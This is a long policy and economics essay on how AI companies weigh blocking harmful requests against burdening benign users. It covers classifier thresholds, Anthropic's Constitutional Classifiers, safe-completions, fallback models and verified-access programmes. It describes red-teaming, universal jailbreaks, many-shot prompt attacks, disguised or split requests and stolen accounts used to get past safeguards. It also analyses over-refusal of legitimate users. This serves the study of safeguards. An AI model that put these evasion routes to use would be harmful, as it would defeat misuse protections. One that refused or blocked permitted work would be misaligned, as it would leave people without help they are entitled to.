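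Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard medical version, in which the threshold depends on how much treatment helps a sick patient and how much it harms a healthy one. The paper warns against counting the same risk twice, which a lab could easily do. If *p* is only the chance that the sender is malicious, *H* should allow for the chance that the attack fails. If *p* already includes that chance, *H* should be the full damage from a successful attack.

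A lab also cannot use its classifier's score directly as *p*. Suppose it trained the classifier on equal numbers of harmful and benign examples, and the classifier scores a request as 99% likely to be harmful. If only 1 in 100,000 real requests is harmful, and real requests otherwise match the training examples, Elkan's correction for the base rate gives a probability of about 1 in 1,000 that the request is harmful. The lab would be close to indifferent about blocking it if it concerned ordinary fraud, but should clearly block it if *H* were $1.5 million.

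### Different strictness for different harms

A company should therefore not use the same threshold for every subject. A threshold lenient enough for ordinary fraud would let through far too many requests about biological weapons, and one strict enough for biological weapons would make the model almost useless for questions about fraud.

A filter can be worthwhile overall and still be too broad at its edge. In the example from the first section, a classifier blocked 5,000 benign requests and 95 harmful ones. Suppose the 1,094 most suspicious-looking of these include 94 of the harmful ones, which leaves an outer band of 4,000 benign requests and one harmful one. For ordinary fraud, the whole filter is worthwhile because it costs benign users $7,500 and prevents $142,500 of harm. But the outer band costs them $6,000 and prevents only $1,500 of harm, so the company should stop blocking it. If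 each harmful request would do $1.5 million of harm, the company should keep blocking the outer band and probably widen it.

Anthropic applies roughly the same logic to cybersecurity. The company blocks ransomware and attempts to sabotage power or water systems outright, because these are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. It is more lenient about the search for software flaws, and mainly tries to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Its cybersecurity classifiers do not cover ordinary fraud and scams, although other classifiers may block some of them.

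### Whether a guess can justify any filter

Nobody knows the value of *H* for a biological attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate the harm that AI adds by multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage each one does, then subtracting the harm expected without AI. The researchers had to choose many illustrative values for cyberattacks, and they found the evidence on biology too thin to support any figure.

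A small chance of an enormous disaster can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose someone thinks answering a dangerous sender has a 99% chance of doing no harm and a 1% chance of doing $150 million of harm. The expected harm is $1.5 million, so the threshold is 1 in a million. Imagining a disaster ten times as large lowers the threshold to 1 in 10 million without any new evidence, so a company that reasons this way could defend almost any filter.

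Part of the reply is that *H* measures how much the answer adds to the harm, which the size of the disaster alone does not determine. Explaining how vaccines work adds essentially nothing to an attacker's chances, even if the planned attack would kill millions. A company also has to justify its estimate of *p*, and almost everyone who asks how vaccines work is a student, a patient or a parent.

Critics can also start from the cost of blocking and calculate how large *H* must be to justify it. If a filter blocks a kind of question that 1 sender in 100,000 would misuse, and each block costs $1.50, the filter is worthwhile only if *H* is above about $150,000. Biologists and security experts may not agree on *H*, but they can often say whether a figure like that is plausible for a specific question.

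*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to make the estimate less arbitrary. The developer first estimates how long an attack takes without the model and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. It then repeats the estimate with an unprotected model, and again with the safeguards in place, using tests of how long people need to get around them. Each step still involves judgement, but outsiders can challenge each one separately.

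Better evidence would not remove the need for a choice, because people who agree about the facts can still differ on how to weigh blocking a harmless request against allowing a harmful one. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical statistics, notes that the weighting of errors in medicine is typically subjective and varies between doctors and between patients. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which applies a similar cost rule to attacks that plant false documents for AI systems to retrieve, calls the ratio between the costs of the two errors "a governance input". A patient can at least tell her doctor what she values, but one company chooses the ratio for all of a language model's users, which is a good reason for the company to publish the values it assumes.

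### Harm that would happen anyway

The second objection is that many attackers don't need the model, so *H* should include only the harm they could not do without it. If answering would contribute $1.5 million of harm but nine out of ten attackers could get equally good help elsewhere, *H* falls to $150,000 and the threshold rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000.

Other models often provide an alternative. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, found that safeguards varied greatly between companies and subjects, and that some could be bypassed quickly and cheaply.

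Anthropic applies this principle in its draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which automatically gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, but it would now score zero because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

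A filter that was justified when a model came out can become too strict as other models catch up, even if the classifier works as before. A company that takes this objection seriously has to keep checking what else is available and narrow the filter's safety margin to match.

If several companies applied this objection at once, each could argue that its safeguards achieve little because attackers can use the others' models, and all of them could drop their safeguards. Anterola and colleagues note that one company's protections are less effective if its competitors do not adopt similar ones. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for all companies, which would make each company's safeguards more useful by removing the easy alternatives. It would do less about models that people can download and run themselves.

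### When blocking also costs lives

The $1.50 figure is reasonable for a student who loses a few minutes, but too low for a hospital under cyberattack or a scientist developing a drug. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 helped its protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and the biology filter blocks this kind of help for scientists who have only Fable 5. Delays in such work can lead to deaths, as a successful attack can.

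Requests this important can change the calculation even if they are rare. Suppose 1 benign request in 10,000 comes from someone whose delayed work would cost patients $1.5 million. That adds about $150 to the average cost of a block, and when *H* is $1.5 million, it raises the threshold for blocking from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000. A company that counted only users' lost time would then block some requests that are up to a hundred times less likely to be harmful than the correct threshold requires.

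Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that banning whole cybersecurity topics restricts legitimate defenders too much and still fails when an attacker disguises a request or splits it up. They want companies to weigh the risk of each kind of request against its value to defenders, and to consider how often legitimate users are likely to make it.

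Supporters of broad blocking recognize these losses. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits. It argues that blocking is still justified because fallback reduces the loss, approved researchers are due to get fuller access, and some catastrophes would be irreversible.

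The argument from irreversibility is weaker than it looks, because a patient's death from delayed treatment is irreversible too. A filter that prevented an average of 100 deaths a year from biological attacks would do more harm than good if it delayed treatments that would have saved 200 people a year. Supporters can reasonably answer that an attack might kill millions at once and do lasting damage to society, which a count of average deaths leaves out. They would still have to estimate how many lives the blocked research would have saved.

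## The view that better-designed defenses remove most of the conflict

If a safeguard can stop more attackers only by blocking more benign users, a company must weigh one against the other. Some researchers reply that much of the burden on benign users comes from crude engineering. Moving a classifier's threshold only trades missed attacks for false alarms, or the reverse. A better classifier can reduce both, and a better response to suspicious requests can make each remaining error less harmful.

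Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are a well-documented example. An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. By the end of 2025, a successor flagged 0.05% of traffic on one Claude model. The prototype was deliberately strict, so the comparison exaggerates the progress, but the later versions also seem to have stopped more attacks.

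### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who developed the prototype at Anthropic, tested it by red-teaming, which means paid or official attempts to defeat a safeguard to measure its strength. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 active participants succeeded, though they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by the researchers' estimate. But the researchers called the prototype's refusal rate impractically high.

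The researchers then expanded the list of harmless content from which the classifiers learn, adjusted the thresholds and trained on more varied examples. The improved version refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. It also stopped more of the red-teamers' earlier attempts, whereas simply making the prototype more lenient would have let more attacks through. However, nobody had yet designed attacks specifically against the new version.

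The best-known figures come from a narrower version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added the 23.7% to computing costs mentioned earlier, and it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations.

That increase amounts to only 19 conversations, and Anthropic reported that it was not statistically significant. But if the researchers compared the same conversations with and without the classifiers, all 19 were extra refusals, and a simple calculation gives a true increase of about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

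In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system designed to block questions about chemical weapons. No one broke it for five days, and then one team found a universal jailbreak.

### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

The first system used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, so an answer that looked harmless by itself could get through even if the request made its purpose clear. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses less than half as often, and refusals of real traffic fell by about half. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the pair, because a larger model had to read every answer.

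To reduce this computing overhead, the researchers built a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The first classifier was about a third of the size of the second, and its threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming. It flagged about 10% of traffic, but the system refused a request only if the second classifier flagged it too. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut the computing overhead by a factor of 5.4. The cascade accounts for only part of that reduction, because the newer second-stage classifier alone cut the overhead threefold.

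The next step was to reuse work that Claude does anyway. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *k*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *k* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one of Google's Gemma models would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

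A probe that checks an answer as it appears can easily raise a false alarm, because one odd word may score high enough to stop the answer. The researchers therefore averaged scores over 16 tokens during training and heavily penalised confident false alarms. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, the probe alone stopped almost as many attacks as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

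In the final system, the probe checks every exchange. If its score is high enough, the separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system decides by a weighted average of the two scores, 55% probe and 45% classifier. Anthropic tested this system on real traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, recording what it would block without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation.

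The table compares the four versions. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer containing at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 (13 in 695,000) |
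| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 (2 in 226,000) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 (5 in 569,000) |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 (1 in 198,000) |

Computing requirements fell sharply, but refusals fell much less. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure came from a small sample and from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older system, it refused 0.073% of real traffic. By that closer comparison, refusals fell by about a third. The last step raised them slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%.

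The evidence of better protection is also thin because the counts are so small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The final system's single weakness could therefore partly reflect luck. The researchers also changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds.

### Why the first stage can be wrong so often

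A classifier that wrongly flagged one benign request in ten would be intolerable if each flag meant a refusal. In the earlier example of 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, suppose the first stage flags 10% of the benign requests and 99 of the harmful ones. If the system refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 1 million benign requests a day.

In a cascade, these requests go to the second stage instead. If that stage flags 0.5% of the benign requests it receives and 95 of the 99 harmful ones, the system refuses about 5,000 benign requests and stops 95 harmful ones. The rates multiply:

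overall false-positive rate = 10% × 0.5% = 0.05%

overall catch rate = 99% × 96% = 95%

For the other 995,000 benign requests, the first stage's mistake uses some extra computing power and may add a short delay. If the first stage uses 1 unit of computing power per request and the second uses 3, the cascade averages 1 + (10% × 3) = 1.3 units per request, compared with 3 units for running the second stage on every request.

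A company must measure the second stage's false positive rate on benign requests that the first stage has already flagged. These look more suspicious than the average benign request, so a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of all benign requests will flag a larger share of them. If the first stage flags 10% of benign requests, multiplying 10% by 0.1% would give far too low an estimate of the false positives that remain after both stages.

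A cascade can also miss more, because the catch rates multiply too. The security blog mbgsec (2026) gives figures for a two-stage filter that Anthropic built for a different task, deciding whether an AI agent is about to exceed what its user asked for. The second stage cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, but it raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The miss rates are based on only 52 actions, but they show that a cascade can reduce the burden on users partly by letting more harm through.

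### Safe answers instead of refusals

Even an accurate classifier forces a choice between answering and refusing, as did the training OpenAI used for older models such as o3. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this choice suits dual-use requests badly. In their example, a user asks about an electrical circuit for igniting a material common in fireworks. Two versions of the question asked for the same information, but o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded more suspicious.

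OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion, trains a model to give the most useful answer that its safety rules allow. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises on further requests while automated graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (*h*) and safety (*s*). The reward for an answer is

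*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the explanation. A model can also earn a high helpfulness score by offering a good alternative to what the user asked for.

To test the method, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training and gave them about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive topics. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of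 the time and the other model more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's.

Benign users may have gained less than these results suggest. In the test on 9,000 prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point for prompts the grader classed as malicious, but only slightly for benign and dual-use ones. The automated helpfulness scores also excluded unsafe answers. A fireworks technician might have got exact figures from o3. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, declines to give them and suggests the manufacturer's data. If the grader classes o3's answer as unsafe, the comparison doesn't count the loss of those figures.

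Safe-completion therefore makes a refusal less frustrating, but some benign users still don't get the details they need. Later work such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the same boundary between answering and refusing but tries to make refusals more explanatory and constructive.

### Fallback to a weaker model

Fallback can give the user a complete answer from a model that would be less useful to an attacker. The design depends on the difference in capability between the two models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Claude Opus 5 has no biology fallback because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects. The stronger Opus 5.5 has one, which sends dual-use biology requests to Opus 5.

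Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a version for software developers, who have to switch it on. The system sends a blocked request to the model Anthropic recommends for that subject, or to up to three models in an order the developer chooses. If the block comes partway through an answer the user is already reading, the weaker model continues from the text written so far. For about an hour afterward, the system normally sends the rest of the conversation straight to the weaker model. This avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail, but harmless follow-up questions also get weaker answers.

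OpenAI has used a similar design in Codex, its coding tool. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex sent requests with signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity to an older model, GPT-5.2. If a user was flagged repeatedly, Codex sent all of their requests to GPT-5.2 until they obtained trusted access or the restriction ended.

Fallback can also lead a company to make more errors, because each one does less harm to a benign user. In the previous section's example, a refusal costs a benign user $1.50 and answering a harmful request adds $1.5 million of harm, so the company should refuse when the probability that a request is harmful exceeds about 1 in a million. Suppose fallback lowers the user's loss to $0.15, and the weaker model gives an attacker a tenth as much help. Switching models then prevents $1.35 million of harm per harmful request, so the threshold for switching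 is about 1 in 9 million, and the company should divert many requests that it would otherwise have answered in full.

Fable 5's broad filters fit this reasoning, since Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing* states that the company tuned them "first for robustness". Each diverted user loses less than she would from a refusal, but the total burden can still grow if the company diverts enough users.

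### What a flag rate can and cannot show

Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The paper, however, reports the share of all traffic that the system flagged, and some of that traffic may have been harmful. Let *F* be the flag rate, *b* the base rate, *d* the catch rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

*F* = (*b* × *d*) + ((1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose the system flags 5,000 of 10 million requests and catches 95% of the harmful ones. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, 95 of the flags are correct and 4,905 are false positives. If 1 in 2,000 is harmful, 4,750 are correct and 250 are false positives. The flag rate is 0.05% in both cases, but about 98% of the flagged requests are benign in the first case and 5% in the second.

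Supporters of better engineering can fairly reply that the share of requests wrongly blocked cannot exceed the share flagged. To find the actual false-positive rate, a company would need experts to review a random sample of flagged requests. It should separately report the benign requests that fall within its safety margin, because a more accurate classifier will stop blocking them only if the company also narrows the margin.

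Classifiers also wrongly block some users more often than an average over all traffic suggests. The chemical-weapons classifiers of early 2025 wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On ordinary users' benign chemistry conversations, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. The newer probe may have a similar weakness, since Cunningham and colleagues found that, when used alone, it flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

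### Requests that look the same

Sharma and colleagues blamed the high rate on GPQA mainly on the classifiers' limited ability, because larger ones generally made fewer such mistakes while stopping the same share of jailbreaks. This is some of the best evidence for the engineering view. But they compared the classifiers at a setting where each stopped only 20% of jailbreaks, so we can infer little about a classifier that has to stop 95%.

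The low refusal rates also come from a subject where harmful and benign requests are comparatively easy to tell apart. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to turn a nerve agent into a weapon. But in cybersecurity, a defender trying to show that a flaw is real may need the same working attack as a criminal. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt legitimate malware analysis and tests of whether a flaw can be exploited. Vaughan counts dozens of reported false positives in Codex, though such reports don't show the overall rate.

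Biology is an intermediate case. Two months after Fable 5's release, Anthropic cut the model's biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Many of the original blocks were therefore avoidable, but the rest may not be.

A better classifier cannot distinguish defenders from attackers if the only information it has is a request that both send. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for help testing a software flaw, and 10 of them plan an attack. Even with an exact estimate of that proportion, the classifier would have to either block all 1,000, including the 990 defenders, or answer them all, including the 10 attackers. If blocking costs each defender $1.50 and answering lets each attacker do $1,500 of extra harm, blocking costs $1,485 and answering costs $15,000. Blocking is the better choice, but greater accuracy cannot remove the $1,485 cost unless the classifier has other information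 about the senders.

In the previous section's notation, with *p* now based on everything the classifier can see, the lowest possible average loss from a request is

the smaller of *p* × *H* and (1 − *p*) × *c*

Better engineering can bring *p* closer to 0 or 1 when the request contains clues that the current classifier misses. Safe-completions and fallback can reduce *c* and sometimes remove much of *H*. The conflict remains when the request doesn't contain enough clues and the intermediate answers are not good enough for legitimate work.

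An experiment could measure how often that happens. A company could take requests from verified defenders and confirmed attackers, remove the names, and ask specialists to sort them without a time limit. If the specialists could do it reliably, a classifier might learn to do it too. If they did little better than chance, and larger classifiers no longer produced fewer false positives at a useful catch rate, better engineering probably would not remove the remaining conflict. The attackers in the test should know how the classifier works, because a criminal who can copy a defender's wording may erase differences that look reliable in past data.

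## The view that safeguards should depend on who is asking

When a defender and an attacker send the same request, a company can tell them apart only by learning something about them. On this view, companies can further reduce the burden on benign users only by checking who their users are and loosening safeguards for those they trust. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that OpenAI argues risk depends on who is using a model and how, as well as on what the model can do. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the company's public models "block most cyber work" because that work is dual-use, so defenders need a separate way to get help.

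Users can't solve this by explaining themselves in the prompt. An attacker can type the same explanation, and Campbell and colleagues found that saying one is authorised made refusals more likely. Companies therefore offer verified access, which loosens safeguards for people or organisations whose identity and purpose they have checked.

In the earlier example of 990 defenders and 10 attackers who send the same request, blocking everyone costs the defenders $1,485. If the company verifies 800 defenders and no attackers, blocking the other 190 defenders costs them $285. But if it also verifies one attacker, who does $1,500 of harm, the total rises to $1,785, more than the cost of blocking everyone. Even before counting the cost of applications, verification helps in this example only if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of the people the company approves are attackers.

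### Anthropic's programmes

In October 2026, Anthropic merged two schemes it had run for six months. Project Glasswing had given Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, and the original Cyber Verification Program had loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. The merged programme covers all three model families and has three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

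| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised attacks on systems to find weaknesses, and writing the tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
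| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access show government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they protect their accounts. For Red Team Access, a company with its own testing team must also document its security programme, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and provide evidence of the team's skill. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are allowed to test critical systems and explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

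Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The programme also leaves the biology safeguards in place. Approved users can still have legitimate work blocked. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval letter from September, warned that this could happen occasionally and offered a form for reporting it. The October rules contain a similar warning, but Anthropic gives no false-positive rate.

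Biologists have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it as access to Mythos 5.1 for professional research and development, with safeguards designed for that work and all other safeguards unchanged. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it had enrolled the first participants, though it did not say how many, and planned to admit more scientists. It had not set out admission criteria as detailed as those for security work.

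### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber programme "Daybreak" and divides it into Blue and Red tiers. Businesses can apply for either tier, but individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's organisation, security skills and intended work. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals also go through a government ID check. They must be at least 18, pay for a plan and log in with a physical security key.

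Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for work such as malware analysis and incident response. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, only Red reduces them. Red is for authorised security assessments and controlled research into software flaws, and it also gives access to specialised models. An individual researcher with Blue therefore faces the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone OpenAI has never checked.

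Even Red doesn't remove every safeguard. OpenAI tells approved users that it may still block or slow requests that look offensive or too ambiguous, or send them to another model. It also prohibits them from using their access to serve outside customers.

OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a way around them, but only for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, so scientists outside those institutions can't use it.

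### The price of applying

At the rate Herley used for users' time, an hour spent on an application costs $14.50, about as much as ten blocks at $1.50 each. A security tester who is blocked ten times a day recovers that cost in a day, but someone with an occasional question may never recover it. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026), a site about software security, asked Claude Code about a malicious program that targeted Claude Code. The classifier blocked the request, and the notice pointed the writer to the verification form.

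Preparing to apply can take far more than an hour. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must confirm that it runs background checks, controls its testers' devices and restricts their network connections. A security firm needs another approval for each service it offers to clients. Administrators count towards the user limit, and an organisation that exceeds it through Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five more business days after approval.

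Users can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue users and asked them to apply again. It apologised but did not guarantee that they would regain it.

### Data retention as part of the price

Members of the Cyber Verification Program also give up some privacy, because Anthropic requires data retention for everyone enrolled unless their organisation has an exemption. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the programme as offering models without their filters in exchange for closer surveillance, but this overstates how many filters Anthropic removes.

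The 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models, which include Fable, also applies to unverified users. Anthropic introduced the rule on June 9, 2026, and deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that customers who had already negotiated zero-retention agreements could not opt out.

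Anthropic stores the text partly to catch attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. A system that checks each request and then discards it would miss the pattern.

Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers in response to complaints from regulated industries, and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. The system keeps Claude logs in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's software still searches the logs for signs of serious misuse, but it sends any warning to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observed that the customer now has to provide staff to handle the alerts.

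The customer regains control of its data but takes on labour and storage fees. This is a good exchange for a large bank, which already employs people to investigate alerts. A small firm with the same duty of confidentiality may have nobody to do this work, so 30 days of storage at Anthropic could be cheaper, if its clients and regulators allow it.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

A verified account is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one, because it has fewer safeguards. Anthropic reports that some attempted misuse of AI models has involved credentials stolen from business customers. People also create accounts under false identities, and Anthropic says some groups have used thousands of fake accounts to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

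OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their rules to make account theft harder. OpenAI's physical keys stop a thief who has only a password. Anthropic requires members who use API keys to replace them at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, Defense Access no longer allows API keys. Anthropic has also hired outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials. These measures work less well against someone who rents out their account, since the owner can log in for the attacker.

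Insiders are harder still to exclude, because their credentials are genuine. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported developing biological weapons. Such research can have an honest purpose, but confirming that someone is a scientist does not show what she intends to do with it.

Supporters reply that verification adds to the other safeguards and doesn't have to catch everyone. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme with rules that require banks to identify their customers. When an account belongs to a known person, a company can withdraw access and trace misuse to that person. The risk of being traced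 may deter people who would act anonymously.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards weakens this reply when an employee misuses the model, because the warning goes to an employer who probably wants to stop it. But if the organisation itself is dishonest, the warning goes to the people responsible.

These gaps matter more when an approved attacker could do more harm. If a block costs a professional $150, the earlier thresholds allow 1 attacker in 11 approved users when answering an attacker adds $1,500 of harm, but only about 1 in 10,000 when it adds $1.5 million. Helping with many ordinary security tasks therefore requires much less accurate verification than helping with dangerous biology. It also makes sense for companies to block some requests for everyone, since no identity check is accurate enough for the worst of them.

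### People left out

Verification tends to favour people who work for established organisations. A freelance tester can't get Red Team Access, even if she does the same work as an approved firm. To qualify, a small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Students on a paid plan can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, but Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that the tier was meant for researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities, which few students have had time to build.

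Access can also depend on the applicant's country. At its release, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to include more domestic and international partners. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they can count against a hospital because of its country, which it can't change.

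Some people are excluded because of the software they use. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer complained that most prompts to Opus 4.8 were blocked. Anthropic told the developer to apply through Cursor, but Cursor had no application process yet and planned to offer one to its enterprise customers first. Anthropic has since opened two of its tiers to users of other companies' tools that support the programme.

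Forrester concluded that Mythos had widened the divide between "haves and have-nots in cybersecurity", partly because the model is expensive as well as restricted. If large organisations become harder to attack, criminals may also turn to smaller ones that can't get the same help.

Supporters of this view reply that people without access are no worse off than they would be if the company blocked everyone, and that they benefit when approved users repair software that everybody runs. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal. Anthropic believes the true impact was at least five times larger, because the count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. But these figures don't show how many flaws the partners would have found with a public model, or how many they have fixed.

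The first part of the reply also assumes that the public safeguards would be equally strict without a verification programme, which may not be true. Professionals are the users most likely to complain about a bad filter and explain what is wrong with it. Once they have their own access, a company has less reason to narrow the filter for everyone else.

### Measuring whether the burden falls or moves

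Suppose 1,000 security workers are each blocked 200 times a year, and each block costs $1.50, for a total of $300,000. If 700 of the workers each spend two hours applying to the programme, their time costs $20,300 at Herley's rate. The company approves 600 of the applicants, and their blocks fall by 90%, which saves $162,000. The programme therefore lowers the total burden by $141,700.

Now suppose the company also tightens its public filter because professionals have another route, and the other 400 workers are blocked 500 times a year instead of 200. That adds $180,000, so the total burden is $38,300 higher than before the programme began. A survey of approved users would still report a great success. (All of these inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out misuse.)

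To distinguish the two cases, a company would have to publish how often it blocks benign users before and after approval, and how often it blocks comparable users who never applied or were turned down. Approval rates by country and type of applicant would show who is left out, and unfinished applications would show whom the process discourages. The company would also need to report how many approved accounts it later caught misusing the model, and how many of those were stolen.

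Anthropic publishes target waiting times, but not actual ones or the share of applicants it approves. It could measure part of the benefit by comparing how often it blocks teams whose Red Team applications it has approved with how often it blocks similar teams still waiting. The comparison would be fair as long as the company does not review the strongest applications first.

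## What benign users lose in tests and studies

Supporters and critics of jailbreak defenses disagree first about how much benign users lose. The amounts in the earlier examples, such as $1.50 for a block, were assumptions, but researchers have measured part of the loss, usually as the share of harmless requests that a protected model refuses. Their results range from none of 731 requests refused to 398 of 400, and depend heavily on which requests they chose and what they counted as a refusal.

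### Limits on context and conversation length

An attacker can weaken a model's refusals by filling a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, because the model tends to continue the pattern. To defend against this, a company can limit the length of both individual requests and whole conversations.

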